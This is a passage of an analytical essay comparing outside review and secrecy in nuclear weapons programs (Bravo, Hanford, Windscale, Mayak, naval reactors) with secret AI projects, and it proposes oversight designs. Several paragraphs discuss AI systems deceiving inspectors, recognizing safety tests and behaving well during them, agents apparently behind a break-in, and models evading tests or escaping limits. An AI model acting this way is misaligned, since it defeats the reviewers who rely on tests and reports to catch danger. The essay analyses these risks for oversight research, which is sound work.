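| Castle Bravo, 1954 | The bomb's designers and the test's commanders | All the data, which missed the lithium-7 reaction | Yes, but they went ahead | 15 days for the accident, about a year for its scale |
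| Oak Ridge, about 1944 | Visitors from Los Alamos | The whole plant, by special permission | No | About 30 years |
| Los Alamos chain reactions, 1945–1946 | The experimenters and their colleagues | Everything | The laboratory could, but did not | 4 days for Slotin's accident, 6 years for the medical details |
| Hanford's routine releases, 1944–1947 | The contractor's health staff | Their own measurements | No | About 41 years |
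| Green Run, 1949 | The same staff, who helped run the experiment | Everything except the danger from milk | They could postpone it | 36 years |
| Windscale fire, 1957 | A committee that the Atomic Energy Authority appointed | Everything | No, since it met after the fire | Days for the fire, 30 years for the full report |
| Mayak explosion, 1957 | Nobody outside the program, as far as outsiders know | Unclear | Unclear | 19 years for Medvedev's article, about 32 for official admission |
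| Naval reactors, since 1948 | The program's own inspectors, with outside comment on designs | Everything | Yes, inside the program | No reactor accident to report, but 57 years for most *Thresher* records |
| Older nuclear bombs, 1974–1990 | Sandia's engineers, then a panel that Congress chose | Designs and test results | No | Over 15 years |
| Hydrogen bomb advice, 1949 | Eight cleared advisers | The AEC's secret data | No | Over 20 years for the report |
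| JASON's Vietnam study, 1966 | Four cleared advisers | What the Pentagon showed them | No | 36 years |
| Nuclear safety board, since 1988 | A statutory overseer's engineers | By law, whatever the board considers necessary, but less in practice since 2026 | No | Short, since routine reports go online |

In ten of the thirteen cases, outsiders waited more than fifteen years for the full account. Some programs that disclosed sooner had little choice. Wind carried the Bravo ash to a Japanese boat, and the British authorities could hardly destroy farmers' milk without explaining why. But Los Alamos announced Slotin's accident itself, so even a secret program could choose to disclose an accident promptly.

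### Dangers that insiders missed and dangers they accepted

Insiders missed some dangers entirely. The Bravo designers did not know that lithium-7 would act as fuel, Hanford's staff in 1949 did not know that milk was the main route for iodine, and weapon designers trusted computer models that did not show a flaw in their artillery shells. A reviewer with the power to stop work would have made no difference in these cases, because nobody saw a reason to stop. Better measurements, or someone with different assumptions, might have helped.

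Insiders knew about most of the dangers. Hanford's managers knew that iodine was going up the stacks. Los Alamos already had a report on Daghlian's death before Slotin's fatal accident, and the *Thresher*'s shipyard had found bad pipe joints. Windscale's managers overruled staff who objected to the flammable cartridges, and defense officials kept the old bombs in service for years after Sandia warned about them. More information would have changed little in these cases, since the people in charge already had it. The programs needed someone who could refuse to let the work go ahead.

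Hindsight probably makes accepted dangers seem more common than they were. People remember the warnings that came true and forget the ones that didn't, so managers look more reckless in the files than they did at the time. Still, an AI company should not expect one remedy to deal with both missed and accepted dangers. Admitting more experts may uncover dangers the staff have missed, but it will do much less about those that managers know about and have accepted.

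### What advice and access achieved

Advice alone changed a decision when following it took little money or effort, or when a powerful official took it up. Oak Ridge only had to space out its boxes and add cadmium to its solutions. The filters at Windscale were expensive, but Cockcroft was senior enough to insist on them. The General Advisory Committee asked for much more in 1949. It advised against developing the hydrogen bomb, which the military wanted, and the president overruled it. Many accounts of successful advice come from the advisers themselves, including Feynman, Stevens and JASON's members, so advice probably worked less often than these accounts suggest.

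Reviewers who had access but no power to stop the work usually got slow and partial results. The nuclear safety board waited nearly six years to close its recommendation on Pantex. Sandia's engineers had the information they needed about the old bombs, but the riskiest missiles were still on alert after more than fifteen years of briefings. Cheney took those missiles off alert about two weeks after a public hearing, though the end of the Cold War also helped. The senators' questions relied largely on evidence that Sandia's engineers had spent years collecting.

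No outside body in the table could halt work at a weapons plant, so we can't tell from these cases how well such a power would have worked or how often reviewers would have misused it. The nearest example is the Navy's radiation technicians, who can stop a job but work for the program. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes a board that could refuse permission to train an AI model, which would have no close nuclear precedent.

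### When the program controlled its reviewers

Reviewers recovered from losing their clearances, contracts or access at very different speeds. The government took 68 years to vacate the decision against Oppenheimer, long after his death. JASON found a new sponsor within a month of the Pentagon's cancellation. The safety board needed about two years and an act of Congress to undo the Department of Energy's first limits on its access, and it still lacked full access in November 2026, more than eight months after the second limits. JASON probably recovered fastest because it had several customers, while a lone adviser or a board that oversees a single department has nobody else to turn to.

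Nobody has shown that any of these steps caused an accident. Their effect on other advisers is harder to measure, because scientists who soften a warning rarely leave a record of it. In 1989, Sandia's president softened a warning merely to stay on good terms with the officials who received it.

Agencies have also resisted adding new reviewers. In October 1995 ACHRE recommended that an independent panel review secret environmental releases in advance. By February 1996, a working group of the heads of the agencies involved had drafted a reply that questioned the need for such a panel, according to GAO's *Health and Safety* (1996). Quist writes that officials in this position usually believe outsiders would agree with them if they knew what insiders know. That may often be true, but nobody can test it while the information stays secret. Quist thinks unnecessary secrecy about fallout from bomb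 tests probably contributed a good deal to the public's loss of trust in the AEC.

### Objections to the nuclear precedent

The cases that became public may not be typical. Deliberate releases of radioactivity allow a partial check, because officials eventually searched for them and found hundreds, most of them small. The Green Run was therefore much worse than the typical release, and knowing about it would not have shown how many others there had been. If accidents followed the same pattern, the famous cases overstate the average harm but still give a fair idea of how much could happen without outsiders noticing.

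Even a deliberate search can miss things. GAO found only two cases in more than fifteen years in which a president had exempted a federal site from environmental law. But it relied mainly on unclassified conversations with officials and acknowledged that other exemptions might be secret.

A stronger objection is that production pressure, not secrecy, caused the accidents. Hanford is good evidence, since its iodine releases fell sharply after the war, when the plant was just as secret but under less pressure to produce. Open programs also took risks under pressure. The AEC approved a civilian reactor near Detroit against its own panel's advice, and NASA kept flying the shuttle despite repeated foam strikes.

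Secrecy seems to have mattered more after accidents than before them. British authorities began stopping milk deliveries two days after operators found the Windscale fire, while some people downwind of Mayak stayed on contaminated land for many months. The comparison is imperfect because the Soviet government kept many other things from its citizens and the Mayak contamination was much harder to deal with. If production pressure is the main cause of accidents, publishing safety reports will not be enough to make a hurried AI company stop.

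Publishing more about the weapons would have been dangerous. In August 1945 the United States released an official account of the Manhattan Project, the Smyth Report, and Soviet engineers used it as a checklist of problems to solve. Some safety information was also hard to separate from military secrets. Explaining the Bravo accident meant discussing the bomb's fuel, and measurements of the Columbia River might have revealed how much plutonium Hanford made.

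People near the plants mostly needed simple warnings, and officials kept many secrets that had little to do with weapons. Mark Goodman, writing for the American Physical Society, reports that officials classified a paper intended for an official history of the Manhattan Project only because it might lead to lawsuits. The AEC's insurance branch then gained a formal role in deciding what to declassify. ACHRE found that the public could not see some of the rules for deciding what was secret.

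AI developers have a good reason to withhold some safety findings. A full description of how a model helped a tester plan a biological attack could help someone carry one out. The developer could still publish that the model had this ability and the steps taken in response.

The US Navy's record shows that a program can be secret and safe. But the Navy's operators live beside their reactors, the reactor program's director is usually responsible for them for years, and engineers check their predictions by examining used fuel. AI companies meet few of these conditions. The 2026 break-in at Hugging Face hurt another company before OpenAI knew its agents were probably responsible. A company may also replace a model before anyone has learned much from its failures, whereas the Navy has spent decades improving the same basic type of reactor. In-house review might work in AI too, but companies would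 need to create similar conditions.

### How AI differs from nuclear weapons

Physicists could calculate many nuclear hazards from known laws, as they did for atmospheric ignition. In the AI Futures Project essay *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, Daniel Kokotajlo points out that nobody has comparable laws for predicting what goals a neural network will acquire in training. Researchers also cannot reliably measure those goals afterward.

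The nuclear precedent is weaker for AI because an AI inspector's approval would mean less than a nuclear engineer's. The safety board's staff can check a plant's calculations against established physics, but an AI inspector has no equivalent standard. But a company's own judgment that its model is safe is also less reliable, so it is more important for several groups to look at the same evidence.

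The word "conservative" can mislead people when the evidence is thin. *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord 2022) recounts an argument between Fermi and Szilard about whether to keep the idea of a chain reaction secret. Fermi thought the conservative course was to play down the possibility, while Szilard thought it was to assume a chain reaction would happen and take precautions. Ord heard the same confusion in debates about AI, where researchers call it conservative to assume slow progress and safety experts call it conservative to assume fast progress. A safety case should specify which sense of "conservative" it uses.

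An AI system might itself deceive inspectors, which uranium could not do. In the nuclear programs, the deception came from people, such as the sailors who cheated on their tests and the metallurgist who faked his results. Kokotajlo worries most about failures that lead a system to stop people from noticing and fixing them. He thinks a single failure of this kind could be catastrophic in a system more capable than its developers.

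Safety tests could become much weaker if dangerous models recognize them and behave well during them. Suppose reviewers think a model has a 10 percent chance of being dangerous, and their tests catch nine in ten dangerous models and never fail a safe one. A model that passes then has about a 1 percent chance of being dangerous. If half of the dangerous models recognize the tests and behave well, the tests catch only 45 percent of dangerous models, and a model that passes has nearly a 6 percent chance of being dangerous. The reviewers would also not know how many models recognized the tests. They would need to see how a model was trained and how it behaves in everyday use, which a scheduled inspection would not show.

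AI models are also easy to copy. Hanford's records showed that some plutonium was missing, but a thief who copies a model's weights leaves the original in place. That justifies very strict security for the weights. Easy copying also gives reviewers an advantage that weapons inspectors lacked, because many teams can test the same model at once. AI Futures Project proposes that companies give at least ten thousand outside researchers monitored access to the models they use internally, without handing over the weights. Kokotajlo expects this to put 10 to 1,000 times more brainpower into checking for danger, though that figure is a guess. Ten thousand accounts would also give spies and criminals more ways in.

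Competing companies build AI, whereas a single government program built each country's bombs. Ord gives this as one reason that history may not repeat itself, and hopes that the absence of a world war will make an arms race less likely. Competition might help safety if companies checked one another's work, but it also gives each of them a reason to hurry.

AI development also moves too fast for the nuclear safety board's procedures. The Department of Energy gets more than a year to answer a recommendation and carry it out. Kokotajlo guessed in 2025 that companies usually announced a new ability three to nine months after a model first had it. On the board's timetable, a company could release a model and start training its successor before having to fix anything. Reviewers of AI would need either the power to stop work or very early notice. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests requiring staff to report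 an ability well before it reaches the level that would trigger a pause.

Outsiders can use and test the AI models that companies release, which they could never do with nuclear bombs. The nuclear precedent therefore applies best to models that a company keeps for itself.

### Design features for secured AI projects

Reviewers need a legal right of access, and somebody has to tell them that a project exists. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had authority over classified federal sites, but GAO found in 1996 that it had no complete list of them and relied on other agencies to report their own. Some intelligence agencies had not been sending EPA their environmental impact statements. Even the Air Force's compliance officer said his office might not have a need-to-know for all of these statements. Former workers at a secret Air Force site near Groom Lake, Nevada, sued over EPA's failure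 to inspect it. EPA inspected the site in the winter of 1994–1995, and in September 1995 President Clinton exempted it from environmental disclosure rules.

AI developers could register every model above a certain size, including those they use only internally. The nuclear safety board's three decades inside the plants are strong evidence that a legal right of access gets reviewers more information, but the evidence that such access prevents accidents is weaker.

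The people being reviewed should not control the appointment of their reviewers. The cases of Oppenheimer, JASON and the safety board are strong evidence of this problem but weaker evidence for any solution. The safety board's members have fixed terms, yet four of its five seats are empty, so fixed terms are not enough. Letting members stay until their successors arrive would help. Lawmakers could also bar an AI project from starting a new training run while its board lacked a quorum, so that leaving seats empty would delay the project. No nuclear program had such a rule, so it is untested.

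A second technical team should check the most important safety judgments. Ord argues that the Manhattan Project could have done this for the risk of igniting the atmosphere without breaking secrecy, by asking one group to make the strongest case against going ahead and another to analyze the problem from scratch. *Security Mindset in the Manhattan Project* defends the original check, arguing that some of the best physicists of their generation did the calculations and reviewed them together. Ord would reply that a typical academic paper gets more outside review than those calculations did.

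The rest of the wartime record supports Ord. American scientists assumed for about two years that a uranium bomb would use slow neutrons, which would have made it fizzle, until the British corrected them. The British measured graphite wrongly and learned of the mistake from the Americans, but nobody corrected a similar German error. These mistakes were about how to build a bomb, not whether it was safe, but missing the lithium-7 reaction was the same kind of mistake. The evidence that a second team helps is therefore fairly strong, as long as the two teams do not share assumptions. That independence may be hard to achieve in AI, where many safety researchers have worked at the same few companies.

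Staff also need a protected route to the legislature. Sandia's warning about the old bombs reached the Energy Secretary only after Senator Glenn heard it. Staff may not be able to rely on the president, because Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project expects the leaders of a secret AGI project to bring the White House in early, so that the president would see a later whistleblower as a traitor. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests strengthening whistleblower law to protect employees who reasonably believe that speaking up would make a catastrophe less likely, without requiring them to show a "substantial and specific danger".

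The evidence for this route is moderate, because a legislature that hears a warning may not act on it. During the war, Representative Albert Engel threatened to raise the Manhattan Project on the House floor but eventually relented, according to Wellerstein. In October 1986, *American Nuclear Guinea Pigs*, a report by the House Subcommittee on Energy Conservation and Power, used the Department of Energy's own documents to describe three decades of radiation experiments on Americans. President Clinton did not appoint ACHRE to investigate until 1994.

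Information about safety should stay secret only for a fixed time. In 1994 the United States secretly moved highly enriched uranium from Kazakhstan to Oak Ridge. The Department of Energy assessed the environmental risks in a classified document and told the public about it once the uranium had arrived. Officials can keep a secret briefly without hiding it for decades, but the table shows how long they waited when nothing forced them to disclose it. California and New York already set deadlines for reporting AI incidents to the state, and there should also be a deadline for telling the public.

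The AEC let its insurance branch help decide what to release, so someone outside an AI company should decide whether delaying disclosure is justified. The National Academies proposed a board of outsiders to advise the Department of Energy on declassification, which could be a model for AI. It is less certain that earlier disclosure would have reduced harm. If warned, Hanford's neighbors could have given their children less fresh milk, but only after scientists understood the danger.

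Finally, projects should share what they know about hazards even when they keep their designs secret. At Oak Ridge, a short explanation of how neutrons behave removed most of the danger without revealing how to build a bomb. The story depends largely on Feynman's word, but later accidents in processing plants confirmed that solutions of fissile material were the main danger. Knowledge could also be held up for more ordinary reasons. According to Ord, the head of the early American uranium program kept a vital British report from his own scientists for five months.

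Competing AI companies could tell one another how a model evaded a test or escaped its limits without sharing the model's weights or training methods. The Oak Ridge case is good evidence that such sharing can reveal few secrets, but weaker evidence that companies would do it. The Army could order two of its own sites to share information, whereas rival companies would have to agree to share it or be required to by law.
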